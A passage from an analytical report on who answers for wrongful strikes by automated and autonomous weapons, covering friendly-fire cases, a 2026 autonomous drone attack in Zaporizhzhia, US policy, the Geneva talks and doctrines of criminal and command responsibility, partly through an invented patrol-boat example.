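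Kuwaiti forces were on high alert. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port shortly before, and the sky was crowded with aircraft, missiles and drones. Investigators were checking whether the IFF equipment had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight routes and whether the two sides could talk to each other.

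There is no published finding about who was at fault. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, lists the three losses as friendly fire. If the account of the pilot is right, he made the same mistake three times in a row with no software choosing his targets, which shows that humans as well as machines can repeat an error.

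### Zaporizhzhia, 2026: a drone without an operator

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation of 24 August, operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The rules the operators were following are not public.

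The operators had picked only the petrol station, and the drones had no radio link to them. Near the station, the software on one drone chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed its target and hit a block of flats, where people were sheltering close to the explosion. Both armies routinely use drones that follow a target by themselves in the last seconds of an attack, but in those cases an operator has already picked the specific target.

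Almost everything known about the software comes from Ukrainian officials and from drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. They say the drones had cameras but no antennas. They also say the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could read in its code what it was programmed to find. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the *Times* reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones. The article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. According to Outlook India (2026), Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting.

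The physical evidence makes it fairly likely that no operator was steering the drone at the end. The claim that it was aiming at propane tanks is weaker, because it depends on Ukraine's reading of the code and on a guess about what was in the camera's view.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the *Times* that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Fully autonomous drones may have killed soldiers earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

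The kind of mistake is also unclear. In the other cases, a person or system mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for an enemy. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have recognised the tanks correctly and then flown badly. A remotely piloted drone can miss too, but this one had no radio link, so no operator could call off the attack on seeing people nearby.

Nobody has yet answered for the deaths. Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over the attack for violating the laws and customs of war with intentional killing, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. Prosecutors may not need to decide who or what selected the propane tanks. People sent armed drones to a petrol station in a city, and if that was a crime, the software's later selection of a target does not excuse them. Responsibility would be harder to assign if they had aimed the drones at an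 army depot and the software had selected the petrol station.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Elish adapted the term from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

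The watch officer in the patrol-boat example, who had twenty seconds to overrule other people's work, is in this position. An inquiry could truthfully record that the officer had the power to stop the shot and did not use it. That finding would be convenient for the ministry, which could replace the officer and keep the rule and the software.

The real cases fit the idea less well. The 2003 Patriot crews should fit it best, because they had little time, poor information and software they had learned to trust. Yet the British investigators and the Defense Science Board mostly criticized the criteria, the training and the design, and no crew member is known to have been tried. The Navy also treated two captains differently after they gave orders to fire, decorating Rogers and removing Hodges.

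Elish's term covers both the explanation of an accident and the penalty for it, which do not always go together. Investigators attributed the *Vincennes* shooting to the crew and cleared Aegis, though they also suggested improving the displays. No one was penalized. The *Gettysburg* investigators named faulty equipment among the causes, but the captain received the only publicly known penalty.

The Tehran case also shows that an operator who deserves some blame can be given too much. The Tor operator and his commander had real control over the weapon, and the operator fired without the approval he needed, so both bore some of the blame. But they were the most junior people who could have prevented the deaths, and punishing them severely drew attention away from whoever had left the airspace open.

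If a weapon has no operator in contact with it, an inquiry has to look at the people who launched it, approved it or wrote its firing condition. This could be an improvement, because those people often had more time and choice than an operator would have had, but each of them can also blame someone else.

### What so few cases can show

This table sets out how people controlled each weapon and what happened afterwards.

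| Case | Mode of control | Deaths | Known punishment | Payment to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain ordered fire | 290 | None | $61.8 million to Iranian families |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Software classified the target, crew fired | 2 | None known | None known |
| US F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic fire with a crew supervising | 1 | None known | None known |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator fired | 176 | Ten people imprisoned, for up to 13 years | Iran offered $150,000 per victim |
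| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Captain ordered fire | 0 | Captain removed, other measures secret | None known |
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Pilot fired, according to unnamed sources | 0 | None announced | None known |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Fully autonomous, on Ukrainian evidence | 3 | Criminal case opened | None known |

These cases cannot be used to tell whether autonomous weapons make more mistakes than crews do. That comparison requires an error rate for each, and nobody outside the armed forces knows how often either encountered a harmless aircraft or vehicle without firing. Only one case involved a fully autonomous weapon, and poor steering may have caused the deaths in that case.

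The cases are also not a fair sample. Investigators had strong reasons to investigate each one, because the victims were airline passengers, allies or the force's own pilots, or because the weapon was new. Armed forces usually publish much less about an enemy patrol they attacked by mistake. If State A's vessel had sunk a fishing boat at night with no survivors, the case might never have appeared in a list like this one.

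In the five cases where investigators have published their findings, nobody is known to have been punished for writing the rules or designing the software, even when investigators criticised both. Five cases are too few to show that such punishment is rare. Even if these were a random sample, a true punishment rate of 45% would produce no punishments in five cases about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). There could also be exceptions that are not publicly known, because some penalties are kept secret, as they were after the *Gettysburg* shooting.

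The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification. A person in the loop can therefore wrongly override a machine as well as wrongly defer to one. The F/A-18 case shows that a crew may also give a machine permission to fire without realising it.

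## Whether authorisation given in advance is a human decision to fire

State A's naval commander activated the armed vessel six days before it sank the patrol boat, under rules the ministry had approved eight months earlier. A defender of autonomous weapons would say that the commander's order was the human decision to fire. A critic would reply that nobody decided to fire on that boat. The answer matters because the law of armed conflict places its duties on people, and governments disagree about what a person must know before leaving the remaining decisions to a machine.

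### The argument from mines and missiles

The argument that advance authorisation is a human decision to fire starts from accepted practice. When a crew lays a mine, launches a homing missile or switches a defence system to automatic, most people would say the crew has decided to use force, even though the weapon acts later without a further order. Activating an autonomous weapon under known rules looks like the same kind of act. If it is, the person who activates the weapon has made the decision to fire.

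War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on these weapons, uses two examples to argue that authorisation given in advance is a human decision to fire. The first is the Phalanx gun, which fires by itself at incoming missiles after a commander has authorised its use and an operator has switched it to automatic. The second is a future air-to-air missile, launched where communications don't work. Its software looks for a target and steers towards it, and nobody can call it back. The author says the only difference between this missile and the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, is a smarter seeker.

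But in these precedents the person usually knows more than State A's commander did. A crew switches Phalanx to automatic when it faces more threats than it can handle, and the gun can hit only what comes close to the ship.

The operator of a homing missile normally knows the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. Under its definitions, an operator can select a particular flight of aircraft as a target, but not a model of aircraft. A pilot therefore selects a target by firing an AIM-120 at a jet on the radar, but not by releasing a missile to look for enemy jets.

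Mines are the closest precedent, because nobody knows which ship or vehicle will set one off. States regulated them through specific treaties rather than relying on general rules. As the ICRC recounts, a 1907 treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. A 1996 protocol required armies to fence and monitor minefields and limited how long some mines could stay active. In 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines because they thought such restrictions had not protected civilians well enough.

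The precedents show that activation is a human decision. The ICRC, which wants strict new limits on autonomous weapons, agrees that a person always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The disagreement is about how much that person has to know. The War on the Rocks article also seems to acknowledge this difficulty, describing an uncrewed aircraft with authority to attack enemy bombers in a war zone as "a harder case".

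### What the law asks of the person who decides

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains the main rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified it, but the ICRC considers its basic duties binding on all states as customary law. Article 51 prohibits attacks that strike military targets and civilians without distinction, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

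Article 57, on precautions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

Critics of pre-authorisation argue that these articles require a judgement about a particular attack, and that this judgement depends on the facts at the time. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target during the trip, but not after the army returns it. According to the critics, a person who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing the target, time or place cannot have made the judgement the law requires.

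This conclusion goes too far. A commander who does not know which ship will trigger the weapon may still know enough about every ship that could to judge the attack in advance. This is the case if the weapon responds only to the sonar signature of one type of enemy submarine and no other vessel nearby sounds like it. The legal test also concerns expected harm, which leaves room for uncertainty. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a barracks an hour's flight away also does not know who will be standing outside when it lands.

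In the ICRC's more careful version of the argument, commanders must ensure, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it could make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, because no person assesses the strike after that point. It acknowledges that opinions differ. On the rival view, the attack begins when the weapon selects a target, but the legal duties would then arise when there may be nobody able to carry them out.

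The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking precautions. A supporter of pre-authorisation could object that Article 57 requires only what is feasible, and that a commander who has lost contact with a weapon cannot check its targets. But if the commander could have used another weapon that allowed a person to check the target or give a warning, the law may require that weapon. The ICRC also says that advance instructions are not enough, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after the attack starts. If the attack starts at activation, that duty seems to last as long as the patrol.

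### One hour in a strait, six months in an ocean

Articles 51 and 57 govern armed conflict and the patrol-boat example is set in peacetime, but both raise the same question of what the commander knew. Both arguments can be tested by changing the patrol's length and area. The figures below reuse two invented rates: the vessel meets five harmless boats a day, and after supervision it has a 0.1% chance of firing wrongly at each one.

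| What the commander has to judge | One hour in one strait | Six months in an ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic in the area | Visible on radar at activation | A guess based on earlier months |
| Relations with State B | Known that morning | Could include talks, a crisis or a rescue at sea |
| Harmless boats the vessel will meet | About 0.2 | About 910 |
| Chance of at least one wrongful shot | About 0.02% | About 60% |

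The commander's knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day of a change that matters to the decision, such as the start of talks. The chance of at least one such change is about 0.04% over an hour and 84% over six months (1 − 0.99^182).

The argument from accepted practice cannot explain why the length of an authorisation matters. If activating the vessel for an hour is a human decision to fire, then so is activating it for six months or ten years, since the commander gives the same order each time. To avoid that result, a defender has to add that the commander must know the likely circumstances as well as the rules, which is most of what the critics want.

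The strict version of the critics' argument rules out too much. It rules out the one-hour patrol too, because the commander still does not know which boat will come. It would also rule out Phalanx in automatic mode, and few governments would accept that.

The ICRC's test fits both cases better because it depends on whether the commander could foresee the possible strikes well enough to judge them. That is much easier for an hour's patrol in a strait. But State A's vessel does badly on this test even on the short patrol, because anyone could have foreseen that it might meet a curious crew and fire on them. A shorter patrol makes such a meeting less likely but doesn't make the shot any more justified.

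The test also helps identify who made the decision. The ministry official who wrote the rules knew neither the area nor the week, and the watch officer could only stop a shot the vessel had already selected. The naval commander chose the area and the start date, so the commander's order is the best candidate for the human decision to fire. This does not settle whether the commander could face criminal charges.

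### Control, judgement and context

Campaigners want "meaningful human control", one of three phrases that dominate the debate over what people must do. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). No treaty defines "meaningful human control". Its supporters generally mean that a person understands the weapon and the situation well enough to limit what the weapon attacks, and can step in if something goes wrong. They disagree on whether that person must be able to step in at the moment of the strike.

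The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgement over the use of force. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "target selection" but not this phrase. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version again left it unexplained, and Human Rights Watch called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The War on the Rocks article explains the phrase as an informed human decision before the use of force, which ensures accountability and compliance with the law.

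The ICRC asks for "context-specific" human assessment and judgement. People may leave technical tasks to a machine, but they must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful, using what they know about the particular circumstances.

These phrases are closer in meaning than people arguing about them suggest. If "informed" in the American explanation means informed about the likely targets and surroundings, it means much the same as "context-specific". The ICRC quotes a 2022 statement by 70 states that combined several versions by calling for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement".

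The standards still lead to different results for State A. The ministry could say that a written rule, a trained commander and a watch officer together provide an appropriate level of judgement, and no definition would prove it wrong. It would be harder to call control meaningful when the watch officer has twenty seconds to react and three other vessels to supervise. Under the ICRC's standard, the commander would have to show that the firing condition could distinguish a curious crew from a hostile one.

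### Limits on target, time, area and supervision

Because general phrases are so open to dispute, the ICRC also proposes specific rules. It would ban weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would probably include many that keep learning after activation. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. A soldier raising his hands to surrender may look to a sensor like one raising a weapon, and a person's legal status can change within seconds.

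For other autonomous weapons the ICRC proposes these restrictions:

- **Target type:** only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars, because their status changes little between activation and strike.
- **Duration and area:** limits that keep the possible situations few enough for a commander to assess in advance.
- **Scale:** a limit on how many times the weapon may engage.
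- **Surroundings:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person able to intervene in time and switch the weapon off, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

These restrictions would help State A to different degrees. A 12-hour time limit would have forced the commander to check at least eleven times before the sinking whether the situation had changed. A limit of one engagement would not have saved the patrol boat, but it would have prevented the same mistake the next night. The rule about surroundings would probably have kept the vessel out of any disputed waters that fishing boats use.

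The restriction on target type helps least. A naval patrol boat is a military object by nature, so in a war the vessel could lawfully attack it without judging its intentions. In peacetime only the boat's behaviour could justify an attack, and a restriction on target type does not take behaviour into account.

Limits also have a military disadvantage, which is greatest where autonomy is most useful. The War on the Rocks article supports these weapons partly because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If State A's vessel needs a renewed order by radio every 12 hours, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the radio. State A might reasonably refuse that risk in a war. The case for accepting it is stronger in peacetime, because State A loses little if the vessel cannot fire for a night, while firing wrongly may start a conflict.

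### What US policy requires

The 2023 directive already requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. But the directive sets no maximum for either time or area, so a six-month patrol across an ocean could comply if the commander intended one.

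The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. The War on the Rocks article says the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". It argues for dropping the "loop" vocabulary altogether because it suggests continuous oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack. According to CNAS, Paul Scharre led the working group that produced the original 2012 version.

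The directive's main safeguard is a senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

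Several types of weapon are exempt from this review, though they still go through ordinary testing and legal checks. One exemption covers supervised weapons that engage equipment rather than people to defend crewed ships or occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Another covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It is looser because it does not require the attack to be urgent or massed, even though there may be nobody on board to protect.

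If State A had copied these rules, its vessel might have avoided senior review because it was defending itself under a watch officer's supervision. That would depend on whether a patrol boat with a crew counts as a "materiel target", which the Department of Defense does not specify in the directive.

These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

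The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. No updated text is known to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy. Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the memorandum in June in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote that people had already expected an update and that its value would depend on its contents, which were still unknown. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, wanted Congress to write the revised rules into law once they appeared.

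The Pentagon approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision says that humans currently initiate actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI, and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tools they use.

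A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be accurate for the systems the department calls AI, but Phalanx and Patriot already have automatic modes. The official was describing a practice that the directive does not require, so the Pentagon could change it without breaking its own policy.

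The Pentagon is building an organisation to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for uncrewed systems should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Some of the resistance has come from the AI company Anthropic, which would not drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which makes it harder for a supplier to insist on a human decision that the directive does not require.

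### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed an international agreement on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Russia, the United States and others prevented agreement on limits at the 2021 review conference, and the parties sent the subject back to a group of experts.

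Before the next review conference, in Geneva on 16–21 November 2026, the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be legally binding, Anews reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

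The mandate uses the verb "develop" as a compromise, because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that most countries wanted a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. Under the mandate, the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

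The press accounts of the November meeting contain little about why the two powers objected. According to Stern, the US delegation said in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify existing law and promote responsible behaviour. Stern described Russia as unwilling to restrict itself in advance and attributed both countries' reluctance to their large arms industries, though neither government gave that reason.

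Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how much they had gained. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. The ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General had asked governments in 2023 to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026.

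Support is much broader at the UN General Assembly, where decisions do not need consensus. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions do not bind governments, and in Geneva a single state can still block what the 163 want. In 2021 campaigners suggested that willing states could make their own treaty outside the convention, as states had done with anti-personnel mines. That would be quicker, but the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out.

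Even a binding protocol might not settle the patrol-boat example, because the convention regulates armed conflict and State A's vessel fired in peacetime under standing ROE. Rules on weapon design could still affect the vessel, since State A would presumably use the same vessel in peace and war. But limits on how long it may patrol and what it may attack might not apply until a conflict had begun.

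## Criminal and disciplinary responsibility of individuals

State A's vessel sank the patrol boat in peacetime, which limits the charges a prosecutor could bring. War crimes are serious violations of the law of armed conflict. As Gaeta explains in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), a person can commit a war crime only during an armed conflict and in connection with it.

Replying that the shot itself started an armed conflict would not help a prosecutor. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) did hold in 1995 that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, but in such a conflict the patrol boat would be a lawful target. The prosecutor would have a better case under State A's ordinary criminal law and its military law.

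### Homicide and neglect of duty in peacetime

Most legal systems grade homicide by the killer's state of mind. Murder usually requires an intention to kill or something close to it. Lesser offences cover people who knowingly took an unjustified risk (recklessness) or who should have noticed a risk but did not (negligence).

The naval commander intended the vessel to kill anyone who showed hostile intent. The obvious defence is self-defence, for which criminal courts usually ask whether the accused believed that force was necessary and whether that belief was reasonable. But the commander had no belief about the patrol boat when the vessel fired. Six days earlier, the commander had believed only that the vessel would recognise an attack if one came.

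Civilian courts have dealt with a similar problem. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court upheld the assault conviction of a man whose pistol, rigged to fire when someone opened his garage door, hit a teenage boy. The court refused to judge the man as if he had been present, partly because someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary. A military court might distinguish this case, since a navy has more authority to use force than a householder and the vessel gave a warning.

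Negligence would be easier to prove. The US military defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, SIPRI, Stockholm, 2022). US military law allows a charge of negligent homicide on that basis. It also punishes dereliction of duty, which covers neglecting an assigned task even if nobody dies.

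On this test, the official who approved the weapon may be easier to convict than the watch officer, who had twenty seconds to react. The official had time to ask what the vessel would do if a curious crew approached quickly with its radio off.

People who supervise machines are sometimes prosecuted. Gaeta describes the conviction of a US driver whose Tesla killed two people in a Los Angeles suburb in 2019 while running on Autopilot. The automation does not seem to have affected the driver's guilt, because he was still supposed to be watching the road. However, State A's officer had four vessels to supervise rather than one car.

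State B might also want to try these people itself, but as foreign officials they would probably have immunity in its courts for official acts. In 2012, two Italian marines guarding a tanker off India shot dead two fishermen, whom they said they had taken for pirates. International arbitrators ruled in 2020 that the marines had immunity from India's criminal courts. That left the case to Italy, where a judge closed it in 2022.

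### The same mistake in a war

Suppose now that the two states are at war, and the vessel misidentifies a fishing boat as a patrol boat and kills its civilian crew. The killings could be a war crime, but they may be harder to prosecute as ordinary homicide, because lawful combatants are immune from domestic prosecution for violent acts that comply with the law of armed conflict.

Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians differently. Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers "intentionally directing attacks against" civilians, even if the attack hurts no one. Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker act "wilfully" and that the attack cause death or serious injury. A prosecutor relying on the protocol therefore also has to prove that the attack caused the harm. Bo and colleagues expect causation to be harder to prove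 if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its decision.

Either way, somebody must have directed or launched the attack. A few scholars have argued that a machine can itself perform a criminal act. Gaeta rejects this and holds that the person who employs the weapon performs the act, even when software selects the target and hits something that person never meant to hit. On her view, the naval commander attacked the fishing boat. This removes one supposed gap in the law, but the prosecutor still has to prove what the commander knew and intended.

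### Intent, knowledge and risk

Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence by meaning to cause it or by being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The naval commander could have had any of these states of mind:

- **Direct intent:** the commander wanted the vessel to kill fishermen.
- **Indirect intent:** the commander had another aim but was practically certain that the vessel would hit fishing boats.
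- **Recklessness:** the commander saw a risk of this and sent the vessel anyway.
- **Negligence:** the commander didn't see the risk but should have.

Under either treaty, both forms of intent are enough for criminal responsibility, but negligence is not. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness or *dolus eventualis* is enough. *Dolus eventualis*, a related concept in continental European law, roughly means foreseeing a likely harm and accepting it.

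The leading authority for including recklessness is the ICTY's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. As Gaeta reads the judgment, the attacker must intend to launch the attack but need only be reckless about whether the victims are civilians. One phrase she cites, that the attacker "should have been aware" of the victims' status, sounds more like negligence. In later judgments, which Bo and colleagues cite, the ICTY included recklessness but ruled out negligence.

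The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which guide its judges, are stricter and require intention both to launch the attack and to make civilians its object. Many scholars also conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness, although they still debate *dolus eventualis*. The ICC can punish an attacker who did not aim at civilians but knew that the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who expected to hit a patrol boat and no civilians did not have that knowledge. The commander might therefore be convicted in a national court that follows *Galić* but acquitted at the ICC.

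Lowering the standard might not produce many more convictions. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in Light of the Mens Rea* (2021), international criminal lawyer Marta Bo examined weapons with some autonomy and AI-supported targeting. She found that even *dolus eventualis* would be missing in most cases where people and machines work together, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and people who trust an automated system may never become aware of it.

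A test report could make the commander aware of the risk. Suppose it gave the invented figure used earlier, a 0.1% chance of wrongful fire at each harmless boat. Over 10,000 such encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.999^10,000). A prosecutor could argue that a commander who had read the report was practically certain that civilians would die. Courts would probably look instead at the risk in the particular attack, since otherwise any air force that flew enough missions would "intend" its mistakes. The argument is much stronger for the unsupervised software described earlier, which was right in only 9% of its engagements. A commander who knew that figure and left the vessel armed would expect about nine in ten shots to hit somebody harmless.

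The law does not settle how much a commander must find out about an autonomous weapon. Some experts want users to understand how the weapon works internally, while others think it is enough to know what effects it will have in a particular attack. Bo and colleagues point out that no one in a large organisation can check everything, so commanders may assume that people earlier in the process tested the weapon in good faith. This protects commanders who follow the weapon's manual but not those who ignore its limits, and a prosecutor could use such a breach as evidence of knowledge.

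### The officer who does not stop the shot

The watch officer's case is different because the officer did not act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) asks whether an operator commits a war crime by failing to suspend an attack when a weapon programmed to attack a tank instead attacks a bus full of civilians. It also asks whether it matters that the operator foresaw the danger.

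Under existing law, it is not clear when a failure to act is a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so, and some national laws punish war crimes by omission. But the governments that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out. Failing to take precautions, such as verifying the target, is not in itself a war crime, though it can help to prove intent.

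A national court that allows liability for omissions could convict the officer if he or she recognised a fishing boat on the screen and let the vessel fire. If the officer was looking at another vessel's alert, there was no intent, so the court's rule on omissions would not matter.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists the three elements in Article 28 of the Rome Statute: a superior-subordinate relationship, actual or constructive knowledge of the crimes, and a failure to take all necessary and reasonable measures. "Constructive" knowledge means that a military commander is liable for crimes he or she should have known about. Some lawyers hope to use the doctrine for autonomous weapons because this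 standard is low.

A prosecutor could apply command responsibility to the naval commander only by treating the vessel as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) defend this approach in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. They argue that commanders can withdraw or replace an autonomous weapon and limit its area, targets and time, much as they direct soldiers. Spadaro (2023) replies in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that commanders have the same control over every weapon, including rifles, which nobody considers subordinates.

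Spadaro also relies on the ICC's 2016 trial judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom the appeal judges acquitted in 2018. The trial judges listed signs that a commander has "effective control", including the power to promote and discipline. They also described duties to repress crimes and refer them to the authorities, which nobody could carry out against a machine. This is a good reason to think the drafters had people in mind, though it may not be conclusive. The judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes *or* to repress or refer them, and a commander who can switch off a weapon can prevent its attacks.

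The lack of an underlying crime is a harder problem. A superior is liable for a crime that a subordinate committed, and a machine cannot form the intent that makes an attack a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the forbidden act is enough. They compare the machine to a soldier with an excuse such as diminished mental capacity, and note that the soldier's superior may still be liable for failing to prevent the killing. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptions for people who can normally be blamed, whereas a machine never can be. Her view is more convincing, because unless someone had a guilty mind, the sinking could be an accident.

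The same problem affects everyone higher up. An admiral above the naval commander has a human subordinate, so command responsibility can apply, but only if the commander or another subordinate committed a crime. If nobody had the required intent, there is no crime for which the admiral can be held responsible. Command responsibility would apply if the commander deliberately sent the vessel after fishermen and the admiral ignored reports of it.

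Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, adds practical obstacles. The weapon may act too fast for a commander to stop it, or communications may fail. A commander also has a duty to investigate only after receiving some alarming information, and it is unclear whether misconduct by one robot counts as warning about others with the same software. It should, because identical weapons share the same flaws. After one wrongful sinking, a commander who left State A's other three vessels on patrol could hardly claim to have had no warning, though this does not help the victims of the first sinking.

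The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable and serious targeting defects can be liable for war crimes under command responsibility, without a new treaty. Yet it also says that the effective control this doctrine requires is "scarcely applicable" to weapons that operate independently, and it does not explain how a court should overcome that problem.

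A prosecutor could avoid the difficulty by charging the commander directly. A commander who knows that a weapon often mistakes fishing boats for warships, and sends it into fishing grounds anyway, is launching a reckless attack. Recklessness is enough under *Galić*, though probably not at the ICC. Direct liability does not cover a commander who should have known about the defect but did not, and command responsibility was attractive because it covers that case.

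### Superior orders and rules of engagement

A naval commander might argue in defence that he or she was following orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, this excuses a war crime only if the commander was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Similarly, under US military law, obedience is a defence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

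An order to patrol with a vessel that fires on hostile intent would probably pass this test, but an order to sink every boat in the area, including fishing boats, would not. Whoever gave the second order could be charged with ordering the crime. The senior ministry official who approved the rules cannot use this defence for the ministry's own decisions.

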